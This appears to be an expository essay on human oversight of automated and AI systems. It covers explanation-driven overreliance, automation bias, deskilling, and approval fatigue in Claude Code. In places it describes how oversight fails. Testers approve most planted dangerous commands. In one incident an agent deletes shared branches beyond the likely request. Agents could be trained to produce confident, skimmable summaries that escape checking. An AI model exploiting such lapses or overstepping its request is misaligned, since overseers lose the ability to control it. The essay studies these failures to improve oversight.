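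An explanation may affect people even if it tells them nothing useful. If the officer's screen said "We calculated this score from the applicant's financial data", that would be true of every score and wouldn't help her assess any of them. Eiband and colleagues (2019) studied such explanations, which they called "placebic". *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites their study as evidence that placebic explanations can increase trust without adding anything useful. So if the bank added explanations and its staff then reported trusting the model more, that would be very weak evidence that the explanations were useful.

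### Accepting right advice and catching wrong advice

Counting correct decisions is a better test of an explanation than asking people whether they trust the system, but it can also mislead. If a model is right about 75 applicants in 100, an officer who starts accepting more of its recommendations will usually make more correct decisions, even with no idea which recommendations are wrong. To find out whether an explanation improved her judgement, the bank has to compare her catch rate and her false override rate with and without the explanation. If she accepts more of both the right and the wrong recommendations, the explanation has only made her more compliant.

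Mishra and colleagues measured reliance this way in an experiment with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 real listings, shown with photographs and specifications, were reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers beforehand. The language model GPT-5.1 gave advice on every car, and the researchers chose the listings so that its advice was right 75 per cent of the time.

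One group saw only the AI's overall verdict, and a second also saw a short written explanation of it. A third saw the verdict and two partial assessments by GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. The fourth saw the verdict and both partial assessments, each with an explanation.

| What participants saw | Accepted right advice | Caught wrong advice | Decided correctly |
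|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Verdict and partial assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Verdict with explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All assessments with explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Each addition to the display improved people's results, and the fullest display improved them most (last column), but the other two columns show that people who saw the fullest display mostly agreed with the AI more often. Compared with people who saw the verdict alone, they accepted about 10 percentage points more of the right advice and 8 points more of the wrong advice. Accepting all of the advice without reading it would have been right 75 per cent of the time, which is better than any of the four groups managed, so the richer displays improved results by bringing people closer to not checking at all.

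The explanations by themselves had a milder effect. Across both kinds of display, they raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Participants corrected 40.0 per cent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is a reasonably good result for explanations, since people accepted more of the right advice without clearly correcting less of the wrong advice, but it is not evidence that explanations helped anyone spot a mistake.

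The result is also not very firm. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by only 2.9 percentage points, which is statistically significant on the preregistered one-sided test but borderline on the stricter two-sided test. Each half of the comparison also included only about 480 decisions on wrong advice. The data are consistent with a fall of several points in the catch rate or a small rise, so "no measurable change" doesn't mean that explanations have no effect on catching errors.

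Whether greater compliance is good depends on how often people's overrides are correct and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Participants in this experiment overrode 30.5 per cent of the advice, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so anything that made them override less was likely to help. Reducing overrides would do harm in a hospital where the doctors' overrides were mostly correct. In every 100 decisions, people with the fullest display accepted about seven more right recommendations than people who saw only the verdict, and two more wrong ones. The fullest display therefore does more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about three and a half times as harmful as overriding a right one.

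### Two assessments that look like two opinions

When the two partial assessments disagreed, participants caught about 46 per cent of the wrong advice whether or not they could see the disagreement. Mishra and colleagues had expected the partial assessments to help most in these cases. A buyer who saw that the photographs suggested a fair price and the specifications suggested a high one would have a reason to be suspicious, and might look at the car more carefully.

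The display changed people's behaviour only when the assessments agreed. Seeing that they agreed raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent and cut the catch rate from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. Participants apparently took the agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had balanced the listings so that the AI was right exactly 75 per cent of the time whether its assessments agreed or not. Both assessments also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. A loan officer could likewise take agreement as confirmation if her screen showed "income check: refuse" and "payment history check: refuse" when both results came from one model using the same faulty record.

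It would be unfair to criticise the participants for ignoring disagreement, since it did not indicate an error in this experiment. In a working system it might, and people could learn to use it if they found out afterwards when the AI had been wrong, but the participants got no such feedback. Their mistake was to treat agreement as informative. Earlier research cited by Mishra and colleagues suggests that warnings may not prevent this mistake. People told to give weight only to independent sources were still swayed when sources that relied on each other agreed.

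The overall pattern extends beyond used cars. Mishra and colleagues' review of earlier experiments describes work by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues got a result much like the used-car one, in which people accepted correct advice more often and corrected incorrect advice no less often. A meta-analysis of many such experiments found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further.

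### Well-written reasons for rejecting a proposal

People paid a few pounds to judge used cars may take the task less seriously than people making judgements for an organisation they belong to. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at MIT Solve, which funds and supports social ventures. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 real proposals for a global health competition, making 3,002 decisions in all about whether a proposal should pass to the next round. Of the evaluators, 72 were staff, reviewers or others connected with MIT Solve, and the rest were students and recent graduates.

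Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions. In one, they got no AI advice. In another, they saw whether the language model GPT-4 recommended passing or failing the proposal on each of five criteria, without reasons. In the third, they also saw a rationale of around 200 words, written by GPT-4. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal, which left little time to compare the rationale with the application. The rationale also wasn't a record of how GPT-4 had reached its recommendation, for the reasons Sarkar gives about language models' explanations of themselves.

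An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports how often evaluators' decisions matched GPT-4's. They matched 54 per cent of the time without any advice, 73 per cent with the bare recommendation and 75 per cent with the recommendation and its rationale. Most of the increase came from seeing the recommendation, and the rationale added only a little.

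The average effect was small, but the effect on some rejections was larger. When GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal, evaluators agreed 88 per cent of the time with or without its reasons. When it recommended rejection, agreement rose from 38 per cent without advice to about 60 per cent with the recommendation alone and 65 per cent with the rationale as well. The rationale had the most influence when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a subjective criterion, such as whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Evaluators followed these rejections 12 percentage points more often when they came with reasons. On factual criteria, such as whether the venture had a prototype, the rationale made no significant difference. This may be because an evaluator can look in the application for a prototype but has no similar way to check a fluent argument that a proposal is weak. Experts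 were as susceptible as the students.

Greater compliance didn't bring better decisions. According to the 2025 paper, evaluators with either kind of AI advice did better than those with none, but those given a rationale did no better than those given only a recommendation. A more recent version, as quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, finds that only the bare recommendations improved decision quality. The two versions differ on whether advice with reasons beats no advice, but in both, adding reasons made people follow GPT-4 more and didn't improve their decisions.

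The newer version also finds that explanations reduced what Lane and colleagues call productive overrides, in which an evaluator correctly rejects a flawed recommendation. Evaluators who read GPT-4's reasons for a rejection turned down more proposals that an independent panel of experts thought should have advanced. The researchers interpret this as persuasive text taking the place of checking. The panel's view is itself a judgement, because nobody yet knows which of these ventures would have succeeded. Still, an organisation looking for unusual ideas would presumably care about losing proposals its own experts would have kept.

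Lane and colleagues recorded mouse clicks in most of the sessions. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on factual grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override the rejection, especially if they were given GPT-4's rationale. They may have read more closely and noticed that its reasons were weak. It is just as possible that they already doubted the recommendation and looked for material to justify overriding it.

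*The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the early results, called the version with reasons "particularly effective" for subjective criteria and reported that evaluators were significantly more likely to follow it. But if success is measured by how often people follow a recommendation, a persuasive argument for a wrong decision also counts as a success. Similarly, a software company could show the loan officer's bank that acceptance of the model's scores rose after it added explanations, but the bank would be wrong to take this as evidence of better lending.

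### Predicting the model without noticing its errors

People who understand a model better do not necessarily catch more of its mistakes, so shallow or glib explanations may not be the only reason for these results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested separately how well people could predict a model's output and how well they could catch its mistakes. People who could see the workings of a simple model became better at predicting its output, but seeing how it arrived at a prediction could also make them less likely to notice a large error. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to people attending to the model's reasoning instead of the case itself.

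This could happen in the loan office if a clerk typed an applicant's monthly income as 400 instead of 4,000. An officer who can follow the model's arithmetic sees a low income, a large deduction and a low score, each of which makes sense given the one before. An officer who sees only the score might read the file and wonder why a hospital consultant scored so low. The arithmetic shown to the first officer is faithful and she understands it, but she may still miss the mistake because it is in the data the model was given.

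Someone who could predict a model perfectly would expect its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones. To tell them apart, she needs information that the model lacked or misused. Knowing the model well can show her where to look, for example by revealing that it treats parental leave as lost income, but she still has to look at the applicant's file.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

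The experiments so far have mostly used explanations that people could read but not easily check. Other research considers how much effort checking takes. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which an AI helped people with a reading-comprehension task and explained its answer. Participants could check the AI by doing the task themselves or by working through the explanation, which was about equally hard. The computer scientist Helena Vasconcelos found it unsurprising that people simply accepted the AI's answer. On her account, people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the effort of doing the task, and are more likely to engage when the explanation is simpler.

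Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Solving a large maze takes effort, but following a path that someone else has drawn is fairly easy. When the mazes were hard, people who got an explanation followed wrong advice less often than people who got only the AI's answer. When the mazes were easy, the explanation saved them little work and made no clear difference. This is direct evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, and it helps explain why so many have failed to. The loan officer can read her list quickly, but to test the score she would still have to assess the whole application.

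*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2024) argues that an explanation is most useful when a person can use it to confirm or reject the answer, and that explanations rarely allow this. A maze is an unusually favourable case because a person can see whether a path reaches the exit or runs into a wall. An officer who is told "This applicant's employment looks unstable" has nothing specific to check, whereas one who is told "The file shows three employers since January" can open the file and count.

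Sources can similarly help people catch mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers from a language model. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources, which a reader can open and compare with the claim. The same was true when the explanation contradicted itself, which a reader can notice without knowing the right answer.

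The difference between a persuasive explanation and a useful one can be put as a formula. For any sign that the officer might look for in an explanation,

odds that the advice is right, given the sign = odds before × (how often right advice shows the sign ÷ how often wrong advice shows it).

Suppose an AI's advice is right 75 per cent of the time, and it writes a convincing rationale for 95 per cent of its right answers and 90 per cent of its wrong ones. A convincing rationale should then raise the officer's estimate that the advice is right from 75 per cent to only 76, and an unconvincing one should lower it only to 60. If wrongly accepting advice is as bad as wrongly overriding it, she would do best to accept the advice every time, however carefully she reads the rationales.

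Now suppose the explanation points to a figure in the file that she can look up, and that the figure matches for 95 per cent of the right answers but only 30 per cent of the wrong ones. A match raises her estimate that the answer is right to about 90 per cent, and a mismatch lowers it to about 18 per cent, which is low enough to justify overriding the system. The second explanation may be shorter and less pleasant to read, but it helps her because the figure is much more likely to match when the answer is right.

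So an explanation helps someone catch mistakes when it directs her to evidence she can check herself, and wrong advice is much more likely than right advice to fail the check. The check also has to take less effort than working out the answer alone, or she probably won't do it. An explanation that doesn't meet these conditions may still improve decisions by persuading people to follow a system that is usually right, as the used-car explanations apparently did. But the bank could get the same benefit more cheaply by telling its staff to override the system less often.

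*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a way to tell which of these an explanation is doing. It measures an explanation's value by how much it can improve a specified decision. It separates the improvement that is possible in theory, beyond what people already achieve on their own, from the improvement people actually make when they see the explanation. At the bank, training the officer to read her list is a waste of time if even a perfect reader couldn't use it to make better decisions. But if a perfect reader could do much better and the officer doesn't, the bank should look at how the screen presents the list and how long she has to use it.

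Some of the most helpful information about an AI's advice concerns its reliability, which is hardly an explanation at all. Mishra and colleagues note that the measures that did improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong often gave them this kind of information, such as how likely a particular answer was to be correct or on which kinds of case the AI tended to fail. A loan officer might do more with the warning "this model is often wrong about self-employed applicants" than with a precise figure for how much each input contributed to the result. With the warning, she knows which files to read closely, although she still has to find the mistake herself.

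### Making people think first

Even an explanation that can be checked won't help people catch mistakes if nobody checks it. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* cites Louise David and colleagues' analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. Accepting an AI's recommendation is an easy way to avoid that effort, so some designers have tried to make it harder for people to accept recommendations without thinking.

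In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs they call cognitive forcing functions, in which a person gives an answer before seeing the AI's, sees the AI's advice only on request, or has to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation next to the advice did. They also took more effort to use, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. An organisation that chose software by staff preference would therefore tend to reject the versions that best protected staff from the AI's mistakes. Similarly, one that chose by how much staff trusted the software might keep explanations that contain no information.

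A gentler alternative is to let people argue with the system about parts of a decision. In one experiment that Mishra and colleagues review, people gave their own opinion on each aspect of a case and then discussed their disagreements with the AI. They relied on the AI more appropriately than people who were given a conventional explanation. This approach combines two of the helpful conditions, because people had to form their own view and could then concentrate on the specific points in dispute.

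Léonard Boussioux, one of the researchers in the MIT Solve experiment, argues in the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?* that people can learn to question and verify AI output. That may be true, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the problem. The experts at MIT Solve were as easily swayed as the students, despite knowing their field. Checking AI advice may be a separate skill from knowing the subject, as Boussioux and his colleagues suggest, but the click data are too ambiguous to establish this.

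People may also have reasons to avoid explanations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan in which participants used AI predictions to allocate loans. They readily used the predictions but were much less eager to see explanations that might reveal unfairness when fairness conflicted with their financial interest. An officer whose bonus depends on closing files may leave an explanation unopened for similar reasons, and then its availability doesn't help the applicant.

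Requiring her to record "approve" or "refuse" from the file before the score appears would at least remove that choice. In the case of the consultant with the mistyped income, she would record "approve", see the model recommend refusal, and have to resolve the disagreement. An explanation that showed "monthly income: 400" would then lead her to the error in a few seconds. But if the only income figure in the file were also 400, deciding first would not help her, because neither the file nor the explanation would contain the information that could expose the mistake.

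## Can a person who watches or approves still notice when something is wrong?

People who supervise a system that is usually right miss many of its errors, and they tend to miss a larger share as errors become rarer. Deciding before seeing the score may help the loan officer catch a mistyped income in her first week. But after years on the job, she will have confirmed thousands of correct scores and assessed very few applications on her own. There is good evidence that this kind of work makes people less attentive, but it is less certain that it also makes them less skilled.

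### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who see human operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them still leave them the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. After automation, operators have to check that the system is working and take over when it isn't. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

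An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills she no longer gets to practise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who used to run the plant well but has since only monitored it may control it like a beginner. She may also be unable to tell whether a bad reading comes from a fault in the plant or from her own last adjustment. People usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so she needs more skill than on a normal day.

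Her knowledge of the process fades too. Bainbridge argued that people gain such knowledge only by acting and seeing the results, and retain it by using it often, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The first automated plants could rely on operators who had once run them by hand, but later generations would not have that experience. Similarly, a bank that introduces a scoring model starts with officers who used to assess applications themselves, but later hires people who never have.

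Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring, even though it looks easier than taking over. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

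Even an alert operator has what Bainbridge called an impossible task. The computer was installed because it makes decisions faster than she can and takes more into account, so she can't check in real time that it is following its rules. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company automated the process because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is doubtful that hers is good enough to evaluate the computer's decisions. The readings may also look normal while a fault develops, because an automatic controller can compensate for the fault until it is beyond control.

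Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if managers wouldn't take that idea seriously. She knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She also wanted automatic systems to fail in obvious ways. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

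Her paper relied largely on reasoning from earlier studies and did not estimate how many faults a supervisor would miss. Later experiments have measured this.

### Following the machine, or its silence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system against other available evidence, either by acting on its recommendation or by failing to act when it gives none. *Automation*, Linda Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both forms. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

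Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). The events were easy to notice, but the students with the aid had mostly stopped looking for them. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the instruments would have shown that each was wrong. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

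The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, estimating that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. Excessive trust therefore doesn't explain their behaviour well, and a warning on a loan officer's screen that "the score may be wrong" might have little effect.

Even so, the students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 in 100 against 83.68 for those without it. Their accuracy was about 13 percentage points higher on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about 52 points lower on the 12 where it was silent or wrong. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would do more harm than good once it failed at about one event in five. An employer could reasonably keep this aid because of the totals, but its staff would catch far fewer of the events that the aid got wrong than they would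 without it.

### Losing track and expecting nothing

Someone who takes over also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before they took control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over from an automatic system in an emergency can't do this.

Situation awareness is psychologists' term for a person's grasp of what is going on around her. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied it with a navigation task in which a computer program gave people varying amounts of help. When the program failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions, and people lost less awareness if they had kept more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people who only monitored took in information passively instead of working with it.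 The loan officer may have the same problem when she reads a file to confirm a score rather than to reach a decision.

Rare errors are harder to catch, even for someone who is actively searching. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. In signal-detection terms, a person who expects to find nothing can miss more without seeing any worse, because they are less ready to report that something is there.

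A better system can still leave fewer errors uncaught, even when the person checking it misses a larger share of them. If those miss rates applied to the bank, an officer checking 1,000 scores would catch 93 per cent of the errors from a model that was wrong half the time, and 70 per cent of the errors from a model that was wrong once in a hundred. She would let through 35 errors from the first model and three from the second. A bank that estimated her catch rate while the model was poor would overestimate it after the model improved.

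### Does the skill itself disappear?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the most cited recent evidence of skill loss. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspected ones on the screen. Four Polish centres began using such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the system was introduced with those done on "off" days afterwards. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

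These doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The odds of finding one were still about 31 per cent lower after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

The study did not assign doctors at random to work with AI, so something else may have changed over those months. Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study for the American College of Gastroenterology, points out that the patients before and after differed in several ways and that adjustment may not have removed all the effects of those differences. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect what they found. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors don't seem to have missed more of the most worrying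 growths. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may have got used to the AI's help and looked less carefully without it, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such fall. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. It counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure related to the earlier study's but not the same.

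| | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. When they no longer had it, they performed no better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. AI made no clear difference to the experienced doctors at any stage. They may never have relied on it enough to become dependent.

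The Norwegian results don't refute the Polish ones. Their margin of error for experienced doctors still allows a fall from about 28 to 23 per cent, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. An editorial on another colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that study's results reassuring. It is therefore plausible that AI assistance makes experts lose their skills, but the evidence is weak. The evidence that people overlook errors while an automated system is running is much stronger.

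### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

People can become inattentive even when they must approve each action, though this should demand more attention than monitoring because nothing happens until they respond. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

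Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on how well these approvals work. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage.

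Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default replacement for these prompts, blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well however long the session had lasted.

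Fatigue is only a small part of this failure. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so breaks that kept them as alert as they were at the start would still have let most of them through. Testers may have approved automatically from the beginning, or read the commands without recognising the danger. The experiment doesn't show which, and each problem would need a different remedy.

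The later decline also has several possible explanations. Testers may have tired, or they may have learned from dozens of harmless prompts that reading them was a waste of time. People who approve quickly probably get through more prompts, so the testers who saw the dangerous command late may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it showed the command at a random point, which would help rule out this last explanation.

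The testers also added little to what the automated check caught. They refused only six of the 116 commands it had allowed, but would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the check's. The commands that got past the check were apparently also harder for people to recognise, so a human reviewer is less useful as a second check than would be expected from her overall catch rate.

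Figures from ordinary use fit this picture but are weaker evidence. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but most commands are probably safe, so a perfectly attentive user might approve just as many. It is more telling that the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, because they evidently do read and object when asked about the direction of their work. But a plan leaves much more room for differences of taste than a command does, so inattention can't explain the whole gap in approval rates.

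Many users have also turned off some or all permission prompts, so those prompts provide no oversight even before users could tire of them. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic was testing its own product, and a low human score helped its case for making the automated check the default, a change it announced in the same post as the result. Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and the check is better than constant approvals. But he points out that the check still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's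 separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

The testers weren't working on their own projects either. Someone whose own files are at risk has more reason to read a command and knows better which files matter, so the 13.6 per cent figure could be too low. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Real ones can be much less obvious. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (versions of a program's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. Someone who had forgotten the exact request would see nothing alarming in that command.

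With so many testers, the average catch rate can be estimated fairly precisely, at roughly 12 to 16 per cent for people like these under these conditions. But because each tester saw only one planted command, the experiment can't show whether one person in seven is a reliable reviewer or everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven. An organisation could find the reliable reviewers and give them the job in the first case, but would have to redesign the job in the second.

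Anthropic also doesn't report the testers' false override rate, which is how often they refused harmless commands. But a wrongly refused command usually does little harm, because the agent can try another way. The time people spend reviewing is a bigger problem. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer with this catch rate would read about 7,400 prompts for each dangerous command she stopped.

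Even allowing for these limits, ordinary approval prompts are unlikely to catch most dangerous commands. People working on their own projects would need almost four times the testers' catch rate to reach even 50 per cent. A careful person who reads every command might manage it, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But an organisation would need evidence that its reviewers read every command carefully.

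### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and adds reasons to expect that agents will make the problem worse. Someone who uses an agent is trying to finish her own work while also checking that the agent acts safely. To do both properly, she has to follow the agent's plan, earlier actions and current state, but this information arrives faster than she can read it, so she takes shortcuts. The paper cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

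Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve summaries because they sound confident and are easy to skim, training on those approvals would reward agents for writing more of them. Users would then check even less, and their approvals would become an even worse guide to whether the agent had acted correctly. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not measure the loop in a working system.

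Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The settings of Claude Code users suggest that people may also adapt by switching the approval prompts off. Mitchell and colleagues consider better explanations and logs necessary but not sufficient, because these tools still depend on the user's attention, which long sessions wear out.

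Mitchell and colleagues' slogan combines two claims, one better supported than the other. Attention can fade within a session, and the decline from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers is some evidence of this. The claim that overseeing agents erodes people's abilities over months or years is much less certain. Much of the evidence they cite for it concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervised it. They point out that an agent's user often does both, but the harm might come from no longer doing the work. If so, a supervisor who kept doing some of it could avoid the harm.

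### What might keep an overseer alert

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies and recommend combining them. Some make the user stop and think, for example by having her record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or by asking her at a risky moment what evidence would change her mind. Others reduce the number of decisions by letting the agent act freely within fixed limits and submit finished work for review instead of asking about every step. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also stop rewarding reviewers for speed and prevent people from giving approvals they benefit from. Software could track whether review times or disagreements are falling, or plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records could be used for workplace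 surveillance.

Their position paper does not test these remedies, but other research bears on several of them. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues directly supports adding friction, although people disliked the designs that worked best. The support for having people make fewer, larger decisions is only indirect. Anthropic's users object to plans far more often than to single commands, but approving a plan leaves the later commands unchecked.

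Training seems to reduce only one of the two kinds of error that automation bias causes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people who were taught about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions, but missed just as many events that the aid didn't report. This is probably because an instruction prompts a trained person to check it, and she gets no such prompt when the aid misses an event. Alberdi (2009) warns that training and new procedures, the usual responses to over-reliance, don't address all its causes.

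In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, crews of two missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as people working alone. A bank that required two signatures on each refusal could therefore double its staff costs without catching more errors, especially if both officers saw the same score before reading the file.

Making people answerable has a mixed record. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they would be held accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing readings they expected but that had not been there, so an overseer's sincere statement that she checked is weak evidence that she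 did.

Rotating people between monitoring and doing the work has some of the best support. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated engine display while they handled two other flight tasks by hand. During the first 40 minutes, they detected few of the automation's failures. Some of them then ran the engine task themselves for ten minutes. When the automation took over again, they detected significantly more failures than people who had only monitored. Bainbridge had suggested something close to this in 1983. The experiment lasted about an hour and a half, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last through months of work. A bank could try the idea cheaply by giving its officer a few files each morning with no score on the screen.

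## Do settings and instructions change what the system does?

Some settings and instructions change what the system does and others don't, and people usually can't tell which from using them. An overseer who can't check every output might try to shape the outputs in advance. Suppose the loan officer's bank adds a slider marked "caution" to her screen, and she moves it from 4 to 6 because she thinks the model has been approving too many shaky applications. The slider works if moving it changes the model's recommendations in the direction its label indicates, by an amount she can foresee. A slider connected to nothing fails this test, and so does one that adds 2 refusals per 100 files one week and 30 the next, because she can't foresee its effect.

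The bank could test the slider by running the same 500 files at both settings and comparing the results. The officer can't do this, because she sees each file at only one setting. After she moves the slider, she will see some refusals that look cautious, but she would have seen some without moving it.

### Feeling in control

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer described an "illusion of control", in which people expect to succeed more often than the odds justify. In her best-known experiment, office workers who picked their own lottery ticket asked several times as much money for it as those who were assigned one, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Langer thought that people treated a game of chance as if they could influence it when it involved choosing, because choice normally matters in tasks that involve skill.

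Later experiments cast doubt on this. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which being able to choose rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted. Someone might ask a high price for a ticket she chose because she is attached to it or would regret selling a winner, even if she doesn't believe it has better odds.

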